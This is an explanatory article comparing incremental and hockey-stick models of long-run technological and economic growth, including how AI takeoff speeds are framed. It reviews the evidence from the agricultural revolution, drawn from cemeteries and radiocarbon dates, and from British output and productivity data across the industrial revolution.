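# Incremental and hockey-stick models of technological progress, and what each implies for self-improving systems

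## What the two models say, and how their curves differ

Incremental and hockey-stick models are two families of forecasts about the growth of technology and the economy it drives. In an incremental model, the growth rate stays constant or declines. In a hockey-stick model, the growth rate itself can rise sharply, so that a few years bring as much change as centuries did before. The name comes from the shape of the curve, which has a long flat shaft followed by a steep blade. Most of the debate concerns world output, but it has spread to artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that could do AI research would be self-improving, because its output would contribute to its own further improvement. Forecasters disagree about whether this feedback would raise the growth rate or only sustain it.

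Technology has no natural unit of measurement. In *This Can't Go On*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky acknowledges that the pace of science is harder to chart than the pace of the economy. Long-run studies therefore mostly use gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Roodman (2020) prefers this measure to population because he thinks output better indicates a society's capacity to innovate.

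### Why the shape of a chart settles little

A quantity that grows by exactly 2% a year for 500 years ends up roughly 20,000 times larger than it began. On a linear axis, where each centimetre of height stands for the same amount, it reaches less than 2% of its final height by year 300 and about 14% by year 400, and it gains the last half in the final 35 years. The curve looks like a hockey stick, even though the growth rate never changed. If the chart stops at year 300 instead, the curve has the same shape, but the bend appears 200 years earlier.

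A logarithmic axis removes the illusion because it gives equal height to equal multiples. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced, and growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line. The line steepens when the growth rate rises and flattens when it falls. Doubling times give the same information. A quantity growing at a steady 2% a year doubles about every 35 years.

A steady exponential therefore counts as incremental, however dramatic it looks and however large the total change. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read accelerating growth as a steady exponential, because the two can look alike over a short period. Karnofsky charts the same estimates of world output over two periods. From 1950 onwards, they form a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the natural forecast is that growth will continue at the same rate. From 5000 BC onwards,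 the line gets steeper and steeper.

Roodman's series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. It bends upward even on a logarithmic scale, which shows that the growth rate has risen. The hockey-stick shape on ordinary axes doesn't show this, because steady exponential growth looks the same there. His figures imply average growth of about 0.05% a year up to 1820 and about 2.3% a year since. The oldest numbers are very rough, but a tenfold error in the first one could raise the pre-1820 average only to about 0.07%. How the growth rate rose and whether it will rise again are still in dispute.

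### One equation for the curves

A single formula covers most of the cases. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his essay, builds on it:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of whatever is growing, s sets the overall pace, and B determines how size affects the growth rate. If B is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential at the rate s. If B is above 0, the percentage growth rate rises as y gets bigger, so the doubling time keeps shrinking, which is called superexponential growth. At B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to size, which gives the simplest hyperbola. If B is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as y gets bigger. At B = −1 growth is a straight line, because y gains the same amount every year, which is an ever smaller percentage of its size.

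Roodman's explanation of why a system's size might affect its growth rate comes from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, which forecast an infinite human population for 2026. Two populations that each grow by 2% a year without any contact also grow by 2% together, so exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a system. B can be positive when people copy each other's inventions, because a larger population has more inventions to copy, and negative when they mostly compete for the same land.

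Now let three series start at 1 and grow at first by 2% a year, compounding continuously.

| Series | B | Year 10 | Year 25 | Year 45 | Year 50 | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 50, 100 and 200 years |
| Exponential | 0 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 | 35, 35 and 35 years |
| Hyperbola | 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite | 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years |

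After ten years the exponential and the hyperbola differ by little more than 2%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 45 years the exponential is at about 2.5 and the hyperbola is at 10, so they are easy to tell apart, but by then the hyperbola is five years from infinity.

If B is positive, the series reaches infinity at a finite date, which is 1 ÷ (s × B) years away for a series that starts at 1. Halving B to 0.5 in the example, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, moves that date from year 50 to year 100. Yet after ten years the series still stands at 1.23, between the exponential and the hyperbola. A forecaster with a decade of slightly noisy data could not tell whether infinity was 50 years off, 100 years off, or not coming at all. Longer records do not fully solve the problem. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the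 trend from the years 0 to 500 reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 reaches it around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 reaches it in the late twentieth century.

The formula also explains a third kind of chart. For positive B its solution is

y = (s × B × (T − t))^(−1/B)

where t is the present date and T the date of infinity. Take logarithms of both y and the years remaining until T, and the hyperbola becomes a straight line. Roodman draws world output in this way with T at 2047, and the points fall close to the line, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as mild ripples along it. The fit is impressive, but some of it comes from the axis. He took 2047 from his own fitted model, and a scale that counts down to a date of infinity already assumes that there is one.

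Doubling times test the idea without any such axis. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. They took about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20, with the latest already past 20 years and unfinished. A hyperbola with B = 1 that began with the same 1,000 years would then give 500, 250, 125, 63, 31, 16, 8, 4 and 2. The lists stay fairly close up to the seventh doubling, but after that the world economy's doubling times do not keep halving as the hyperbola's do.

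Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If the growth rate doubles every 30 years, for example, the quantity grows faster and faster but is still finite at every date. Roodman points out that a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee has solutions of this type. Hyperbolic growth is therefore the extreme case of superexponential growth, and an argument that growth cannot reach infinity does not show that it cannot accelerate.

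Steady growth also leads to absurd results, but later. Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy grew 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, or more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

### S-curves and straight lines

Real growth has limits, and the S-curve, or logistic curve, includes one. Its growth rate is s × (1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1, so the curve starts out close to an exponential with growth rate s. If the series in the table has a ceiling of 10 and the same initial growth rate of 2%, it reaches 1.22 after ten years, matching the exponential to two decimal places, and 2.3 after 45 years, compared with the exponential's 2.5. The curves diverge widely only in the second century, and after 200 years the S-curve is at 9 and the exponential at 55.

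The amount an S-curve gains each year rises and then falls, but its percentage growth rate falls from the start. This falling rate is why the S-curve counts as an incremental model. A ceiling alone does not distinguish the two families, since hyperbolic growth can also reach one. Garrett (2012), in *Modes of growth in dynamic systems*, derives diminishing returns, logistic growth and superexponential growth from one physical framework. A system's growth depends on its past flows of material and energy and on the resources now available to it, and is superexponential when those resources expand very rapidly. On this view, one system could belong to the hockey-stick family for a while and to the incremental family afterwards.

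*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) argues that total factor productivity (how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grows by constant amounts, in a straight line, rather than exponentially as economists usually assume. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that a statistical comparison favours the additive model even when that model is given a low prior probability. If this is right, the exponential forecast, usually treated as cautious, is too optimistic. But Philippon's account of the distant past needs several straight lines, each with a different yearly gain. When the yearly gain jumps upward, the growth rate does too, producing a small hockey stick.

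### Steps and smooth acceleration

The hockey-stick family has two branches. In the smooth branch, the growth rate rises continuously with size, as in the equation. In the step branch, growth is exponential for a long time, and then a new mode begins, also exponential but much faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) is the main statement of the step view. Its modes are hunting, farming and industry.

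A century of steady growth is evidence against the model in which size alone drives the growth rate, because the economy gets much larger without growing faster. It is consistent with the model in which growth comes in modes, since growth is steady in the middle of a mode and gives no warning of the next step. This makes the step model harder to refute from recent data. It also makes forecasting difficult, because the timing of the next mode has to be estimated from a handful of past ones.

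The choice between the two branches may matter less for the distant future than it seems. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Karnofsky quotes Hanson's reasoning that even a slow next mode, with a doubling time of two years, would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings. Karnofsky concludes that the two branches give qualitatively similar projections. Roodman adds that a series of ever faster modes would also reach infinity in finite time, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

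Both assume that the steps continue, but one can reject that assumption. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds little evidence for a long hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution. He thinks the records fit a one-off transition at least as well. Someone who accepts that can believe in a sharp rise in the past and still expect incremental progress in the future.

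### Smooth does not mean slow

In this debate, "gradual" can mean either smooth, without jumps, or slow, spread over a long time. Christiano calls the historical acceleration gradual in the first sense. The hyperbola in the table is smooth, yet it goes from 10 to infinity in five years. The essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of gradualness to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher than its neighbour.

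The confusion is worst over "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AI Impacts records two definitions of a slow takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom means one that lasts decades or centuries. Christiano means one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Every B = 1 hyperbola is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because it completes a four-year doubling four years before it reaches infinity and begins its first one-year doubling only two years before. Yet the curve goes from the start of that four-year doubling to infinity in eight years.

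For this reason, Raemon proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon also suspects that a smooth takeoff would usually finish at an earlier date, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

The sum of two ordinary processes is enough to produce this effect. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* models total output as human output plus AI output, with AI output tripling every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, the total grows by about 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. Someone watching only the total would see growth rise from 2% to 100% within five years, even though AI output grew at the same rate throughout. Hanson's modes can overlap in the same way, so even a step from one to the next need not be abrupt.

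### Outside and inside views

Because the curves are so hard to tell apart early on, a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster consults besides the curve. An inside view starts from the specifics of the case, while an outside view starts from the base rate of outcomes in a reference class of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. McKinsey Quarterly printed an example from Kahneman's own life. While working on a long writing project with a team, he asked a colleague how comparable teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish, odds the team had not considered.

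Roodman applies the distinction to growth. His inside view is incremental. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth slowing from 1% to 0.7% a year by 2100. American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and faster growth elsewhere looks like catching up. On this view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. His outside view draws on the 12,000-year series, which points to acceleration.

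These labels don't separate the two models cleanly. The incremental model can also cite a base rate, two centuries of steady American growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, but that growth rates have risen considerably over the past 10,000 years, and even over the past 300. The hockey-stick model doesn't rely on historical records alone, either. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, which is an inside view because it rests on a mechanism.

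So supporters of either model can appeal to the outside view, and they disagree about which reference class to use. Christiano argues that extrapolating the last forty years of slowing growth is more speculative than extrapolating the long acceleration, even though it feels more like common sense. A reader replied in a comment on his post that world output has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%, and that no earlier run of three doublings seems to have ended with slower growth.

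How much weight that slowdown deserves depends on how history is measured. In calendar time, it covers less than half a percent of Roodman's 12,000 years. Christiano prefers to measure history in doublings, since otherwise the long, nearly static early millennia dominate. Roodman's series contains between fifteen and sixteen doublings, so by Christiano's measure the three slow ones make up about a fifth of the record.

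## The agricultural revolution

Farming is the first of the two major breaks that supporters of the hockey-stick model cite. It began separately in many regions, earliest in China and the Near East more than 9,000 years ago, and reached Australia only a few hundred years ago. These supporters argue that farming multiplied the growth rate of the human population and kept it high for millennia, as Hanson's farming mode requires. Supporters of the incremental model argue that farming replaced foraging over so many centuries and in so many places that the world never went through a single break. Nobody can measure output for this period, so both sides argue from population.

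In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, Newberry (2023) compares six sets of population estimates and prefers HYDE 3.2, a historical database. In HYDE's figures, world population barely grew before 10,000 BCE, then typically grew about 0.1% a year until 1750, and has grown about 1% a year since.

The 0.1% is too high to be an average for the whole farming era. At that rate, the population would have grown about 130,000-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1800, so a population of one billion in 1800 would imply fewer than 10,000 people in 10,000 BCE. An earlier version of the same database gives an average of 0.043% a year between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago.

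The evidence for the flat line before farming is weaker still. Newberry describes all six data sets as educated guesswork, much of it copied from older guesswork. HYDE is nearly identical to a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, who based their figure for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Garfinkel's critique of the long-run growth data starts from the same weakness. Learning whether farming changed the growth rate requires archaeological evidence.

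### How long the crops took

The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe and scatter their seed, while domestic ears stay whole until someone threshes them. *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* explains that shattering leaves a smooth scar on the stalk of the ear and threshing leaves a rough one. Archaeobotanists, who study ancient plant remains, count both kinds of scar in older and younger layers. A rising share of rough scars is their main sign that domestication was in progress.

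The share of plants that kept their grain rose slowly. *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* puts the change in wheat and barley in south-west Asia at 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BCE. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives at least two or three millennia for the same crops. It describes a similar process in Chinese rice, where plants that kept their grain were dominant at one site by 7,000 years ago. *When half is more than the whole* warns against reading the pace of domestication straight from the proportions of scars, since both kinds of cereal turn up throughout the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers.

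Slow domestication is weaker evidence for the incremental model than it seems, because a crop may take 3,000 years to change where people first grow it and then reach the next region already domesticated. In eastern North America, farming also looks more like a result of population growth than its cause. *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (Archaeology, 2016) reports that Codding and Weitzel used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the region's population. It nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing quickly until 5,200 years ago, but the first domesticated plants date from only about 5,000 years ago.

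### What cemeteries record

The best evidence for a sharp change comes from skeletons. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a French researcher, took the people in a cemetery who had died at age 5 or older and calculated the share who had died between 5 and 19. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* explains that this ratio indicates growth because a growing population has relatively more children, so a larger share of its dead are young.

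When farming arrived, the proportion of immature skeletons rose by 20 to 30 percent over 500 to 700 years, according to Bocquet-Appel, quoted in Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006). He and Stephan Naji then found the same pattern in 60 prehistoric American cemeteries. In *When the world's population took off* (2011), Bocquet-Appel interprets the increase as about two more births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* gives a much larger estimate for the Levant, a rise from 4.5 births to 10. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the European cemeteries and also found faster population growth after farming.

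More births do not guarantee lasting growth, because deaths may rise too, and the death rate can't be determined from the skeletons. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, show how sensitive growth is to the balance of births and deaths. With the death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, a population grows by 0.04% a year at 4.11 births per woman and by 0.08% at 4.15. By the same arithmetic, two extra births per woman would add roughly 1.6 percentage points to annual growth if death rates stayed the same.

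Growth of 1.5% a year cannot last, because it would multiply a population almost three-million-fold in a thousand years. Bocquet-Appel's theory therefore has two stages, which *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* summarises. In the first, cereals and settled life raise fertility, and population grows by 1% to 2% a year. In the second, new diseases, contaminated surroundings and a poorer diet raise mortality, especially among infants, until growth stops. So the theory that most clearly supports a break describes a surge from one population plateau to a higher one, whereas Hanson's farming mode requires a growth rate that stays higher.

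### Counting radiocarbon dates

Archaeologists also estimate prehistoric populations from radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from a period should rise and fall with the population. Each radiocarbon measurement corresponds to a spread of possible calendar years. Researchers add up the spreads for every date from a region, then correct for older material being more likely to have decayed. The resulting curve gives relative population size, and they use it to calculate a growth rate.

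Zahid and his co-authors applied the method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, whose inhabitants lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. They compared this with published rates from other continents, including Europe while its people were farming or taking up farming. The European rate was the same, within the margin of error. They concluded that something common to the whole species, such as global climate or human biology, set the long-term growth rate, whether people foraged or farmed.

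If they are right, farming did not multiply the growth rate. But their main comparison sets foragers on one continent against farmers on another, so it does not follow any population from before farming to after it. They point out that the record for North America as a whole shows no lasting change when farming arrived there, but the growth rate from that record is 0.05%, with a margin of error that runs from 0.02% to 0.08%. Their check against world population estimates is also less independent than it looks, and it provides only weak confirmation because it uses HYDE, whose estimates are guesswork.

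The genetic evidence is inconclusive. Newberry cites a 2011 analysis by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain, who found that populations grew five times as fast after agriculture began as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. Zahid and colleagues cite later analyses that date the major expansions to before farming, and regard the genetic results as contradictory.

Their own result is compatible with an acceleration that farming did not cause. They calculate that if the population had grown at a steady 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so its average growth before then must have been far lower. Growth may well have sped up around 12,000 years ago, among foragers as well as farmers, when the climate became warmer and more stable.

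### What an average over millennia hides

A population that grows by 1% a year for 140 years quadruples. If half of it then dies and the number of survivors holds steady, the population ends up at twice its original size. Over 1,700 years, that doubling averages 0.04% a year, the same rate that Zahid and his co-authors measured. They were aware that a long-term average can hide rapid growth and collapse, and their curve contains swings that, averaged over a century, are more than ten times as fast as the long-term trend.

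Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, welcomed the result as reliable. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) were more critical in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* They noted that annual growth rates estimated from radiocarbon dates over several millennia are near 0.04%, whereas censuses and similar records of recent hunter-gatherers mostly give between 1.4% and 2%. At the recent rates, a hundred foragers would have become billions in under 2,000 years.

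To test whether radiocarbon data could miss short bursts of population growth, researchers simulated a population that boomed and crashed every 50 to 100 years, drew 5,000 dates from it and built a radiocarbon curve in the usual way. The curve showed only the long-term mean. In old tax records of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland, the number of taxpayers rose by 1% to 3% a year in some periods and collapsed in others, which suggests that such cycles really happened.

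Tallavaara and Jørgensen still trust the method for long-term trends, but they object to treating the growth rates it gives as a record of births and deaths. For foragers, they argue, these rates mostly track changes in how many people the land could feed. If they are right, the 0.041% rate from Wyoming and Colorado reflects a slow rise in that number, and the calculation of 4.11 births per woman may mean little. The finding that the long-term averages match still holds, but it cannot show that farming made no difference for a few centuries at a time.

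Regional curves suggest that population growth changed after farming began. According to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*, the growth rate on the Japanese island of Kyushu shifted considerably about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming, though rates from such a short window are not directly comparable with averages over millennia. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a curve based on 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean starts to climb about 8,100 years ago, peaks about 7,500 years ago and then declines for a thousand years. That looks like Bocquet-Appel's surge followed by a collapse.

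These curves also have a bias. If settled farmers leave more datable material than wandering foragers, the curve will jump when farming arrives even if the number of people stays the same. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* distrusts the method because it has to track growth just when people are changing how they live and what they make. Downey and colleagues found that the radiocarbon curves correlate significantly with the cemetery data. This makes it unlikely that the European surges are only an artifact of preservation, though it does not establish how large they were.

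### How a small fast sector takes over

The same commenter describes how farming could produce a real break without any sudden invention. The total food supply is the sum of "food we make" and "food we find". Found food fluctuates with no clear trend, while made food starts as a tiny share and grows at a constant rate. The total's growth still speeds up, as in the earlier sum of human and AI output.

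Suppose that found food stays at 99 units a year and made food starts at 1 unit, growing by 0.5% a year.

| Year | Food found | Food made | Total | Share made | Growth of the total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 99 | 12 | 111 | 11% | 0.05% |
| 919 | 99 | 99 | 198 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 1,200 | 99 | 403 | 502 | 80% | 0.40% |
| 1,500 | 99 | 1,808 | 1,907 | 95% | 0.47% |

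The growth rate of the total rises almost a hundredfold in 1,500 years. The faster-growing part overtakes the slower one after 919 years, which is the natural logarithm of the starting ratio (99) divided by the gap between the two growth rates (0.005). The change would look like a corner on a chart of 12,000 years, but the people living through it would have noticed very little. A break in the total is therefore compatible with crops taking 3,000 years to domesticate.

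The example also depends on farming never running out of land. If made food stops growing at 990 units, in about year 1,380, the total's growth rate climbs to about 0.45% and then drops to zero.

Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a more realistic model, with population ceilings for both groups, to radiocarbon dates from three regions. In each region, incoming farmers started at about one-seventh of the foragers' numbers. They overtook the foragers after roughly 175 years in eastern Iberia, 417 in Kyushu and 458 in Denmark. Under the simple formula, those times imply that the farmers' annual growth rate exceeded the foragers' by about 1.2, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points, respectively.

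Those gaps overstate how much farming added to growth. The farmers' growth in the model includes migration from elsewhere, which doesn't increase the world's population, and some foragers became farmers. The samples are small, with 58 to 102 dates per region. The model also considers only outcomes in which the farmers survive, so the fits help estimate how long the takeover lasted but cannot test whether it had to happen.

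### A higher ceiling or a faster rate

The agricultural revolution provides good evidence that population growth sped up sharply in particular regions when farming arrived. It also offers the hockey-stick model a mechanism by which gradual change in one sector could cause a break in the total. But it does not provide a measured, lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's population. The regional evidence fits a series of S-curves at least as well, with each region rising from the number of people foraging could feed to the larger number farming could feed. Because farming reached different regions thousands of years apart, these surges could add up to slow, fairly steady growth worldwide. The world total would then show a long farming mode even though no single region had grown that way.

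The staggered spread of agriculture and the matching average growth rates of 0.04% support the incremental model. But the rate must have changed at some point, because it could not have been 0.04% for the whole history of our species.

The smooth hockey-stick models, in which larger populations grow faster because they produce more ideas, have the least support. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado grew at 0.041% a year, multiplying about 18-fold in 7,000 years. If their growth rate had risen with population size as Roodman estimates it does with the size of world output, it would have increased almost fivefold. But Zahid and his co-authors fitted an exponential, which has a constant growth rate. This is only one region, though, and if land limited the population there, extra ideas could have done little to raise that limit until people began to produce their own food.

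## The industrial revolution

On most charts of the past thousand years, income per person is nearly flat until about 1800 and then rises steeply. The bend coincides with the industrial revolution, the shift to machines, factories and coal that began in Britain in the late eighteenth century. Researchers can try to measure how fast this change came because Britain has written records going back to 1086, whereas they have to infer growth during the spread of farming from skeletons and charcoal.

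Most of these charts use the estimates of the economist Angus Maddison, which the Maddison Project at the University of Groningen still updates. In his figures, world output per person grew by about 0.05% a year from 1500 to 1820 and by about 0.5% a year from 1820 to 1870. But his figures before 1820 cover only a few dates, and for many countries at the earliest dates he assumed an income close to subsistence, which would make the early part of the line look flat whatever incomes really were.

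The bend is real even if the early data are poor, because modern growth rates projected backwards imply absurdly low incomes in the past. *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) attributes this argument to the economist Simon Kuznets. British income per person grew by 0.74% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* (2022). If it had always grown at that rate, income in 1086 would have been about 1/280 of its 1850 level, far too little to live on. Growth must have been slower for most of that time, but the argument doesn't establish when it sped up or how abruptly.

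### The take-off and its revision

Rostow (1960) gives the most abrupt version. *The Stages of Economic Growth* sorts all societies into five stages, from the traditional society to the age of high mass consumption. The decisive stage is the take-off, which his article *The Take-off into Self-sustained Growth* defines as two or three decades in which an economy changes so thoroughly that later growth is more or less automatic. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783.

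Two years later Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, which applied modern national accounting to the period. Charles Feinstein later calculated from their work that growth jumped from 1.1% a year in 1761–1800 to 2.7% in 1801–1830, though somewhat after Rostow's dates.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised these figures downward. Crafts found that Deane and Cole had exaggerated growth by using an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation. Harley rebuilt the index of industrial production, which had given too much weight to cotton, the fastest-growing industry. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports Crafts's finding that output per person grew 0.31% a year in 1700–1760 and 0.35% in 1780–1801, a difference so small that Rostow's take-off almost disappeared. In Harley's figures growth still accelerated, but later, from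 0.33% a year in 1770–1815 to 0.86% in 1815–1841.

The revision lowered the estimated rate of growth but barely changed the estimated size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century. Britain must therefore have been richer in 1760 than previously thought, and some of its growth must have happened before then.

Crafts (2019) compares Feinstein's estimates with newer ones in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*. Total factor productivity again means the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

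| Estimates | Period | Total output, growth per year | Total factor productivity, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1761–1800 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Older | 1801–1830 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Older | 1831–1860 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Newer | 1760–1780 | 0.85% | 0.05% |
| Newer | 1780–1800 | 1.48% | 0.27% |
| Newer | 1800–1830 | 1.62% | 0.19% |
| Newer | 1830–1856 | 2.36% | 0.46% |
| Newer | 1856–1873 | 2.38% | 1.34% |

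Crafts concludes that there was "no Rostovian take off". That slightly overstates the case against Rostow, because the growth rate of total output did jump at about the time he proposed. But roughly two-thirds of the jump came from faster growth in labour and capital. Productivity growth then fell slightly after 1800, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth had become automatic. The fastest productivity growth in the table comes after 1856, when the classic industrial revolution was over.

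These figures are also inexact. Crafts warns that estimates of hours worked are unreliable, and one alternative set implies that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. An earlier paper by Crafts found that industrial productivity had grown faster than the 1980s revisions implied, though still more slowly than the older estimates. Still, a later survey, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), again finds a gradual acceleration.

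### British output since 1270

Most of that dispute concerned the years after 1700. Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues reconstructed annual output back to 1270. For farming, they used the accounts of medieval manors, then inventories of dead farmers' property, then farmers' own account books. For industry, they used sources such as customs records for cloth and tax receipts for tin. No good farm records survive for 1492 to 1553, so they estimated farm output for that period from prices and wages. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

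Broadberry gives growth rates by period, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain afterwards. These are some of them:

| Period | Output per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76% | −1.06% | −0.30% |
| 1550s–1600s | 0.19% | 0.62% | 0.81% |
| 1600s–1650s | −0.10% | 0.51% | 0.41% |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82% | −0.04% | 0.78% |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
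| 1750s–1800s | 0.44% | 0.77% | 1.21% |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74% | 1.34% | 2.08% |

Output per person grew slightly more slowly in the early nineteenth century than it had after the Black Death, which reached England in 1348, or after the Civil War of the 1640s. In those earlier periods the population fell, which left more land and equipment for each survivor, but an economy cannot keep growing that way. By contrast, Britain's income per person rose after 1750 while its population grew fast. Both had also risen in the late sixteenth century, but income per person then fell back.

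Broadberry argues that the industrial revolution had more to do with the economy shrinking less often than with it growing faster in good years. For example, if income per person rises by 1.5% in good years and falls by 1.2% in bad ones, average growth is 0.15% a year when half the years are bad and 0.6% when only a third are. Long-run growth quadruples even though growth in good years stays the same.

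Agriculture's share of the workforce had also begun to fall long before the factories. It dropped from 58% in 1522 to 39% in 1700, more than eighty years before Rostow's take-off.

### When productivity began to grow

Output can rise without any gain in productivity if people work more or accumulate more equipment. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) try to isolate productivity in England using wages and population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period.

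Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved in the meantime, the same number of people on the same land should have earned more. During the seventeenth century they began to. In the simplest version of the method,

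log productivity = log real wage + α × log population + a constant

where α measures how strongly extra people on a fixed amount of land push wages down. The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α, because the plague cut the population suddenly for reasons unrelated to wages.

Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600, growth of 2% per decade (about 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and growth of 5% per decade (about 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860.

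The size of the final acceleration depends heavily on whether α is assumed to be fixed. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, as coal replaced energy that had come from the land. If the population doubles while wages stay the same, an α of 0.54 implies that productivity rose by 45%, while an α of 0.29 implies only 22%. When they hold α fixed, they estimate that productivity grew by 16% per decade after 1800. An early draft of their paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), reported growth of 4% per decade from 1600 to 1810 and then a "rapid acceleration".

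The lower figure is more credible, because land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew enormously, and rents should have soared if land had remained as scarce. Total output still accelerated, but the lower figure implies that much of the acceleration came from the declining importance of land. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model would count the same change as productivity.

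Other estimates of productivity disagree more. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. They attribute part of the difference to an error that created a false drop in the 1540s in the better-known version of Clark's series. In the estimates Broadberry reports, productivity rose by 0.49% a year from the 1640s to the 1690s, then by 0.31% and 0.36% a year in the next two periods. These estimates support a seventeenth-century start to productivity growth but show no acceleration during the industrial revolution.

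### Why both sides can cite the same figures

According to Broadberry's figures, the growth rate of total output rose from 0.49% a year in the early eighteenth century to 2.08% in the early nineteenth. Over about a century, that is an average increase of 0.016 percentage points a year. Nobody could have noticed so small a change from one year to the next, because a poor harvest alone could move output far more. It is therefore fair to say that there was no revolution in the sense of a sudden event.

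Yet total output had grown by only 0.22% a year between the 1270s and 1700. Output doubles in about 315 years at that rate and in 34 years at the later rate of 2.08%, which is more than nine times as high. This comparison somewhat favors the hockey-stick model, because the earlier average includes the collapse after the Black Death. Growth averaged 0.60% a year from 1522 to 1700, and the later rate is about three and a half times that.

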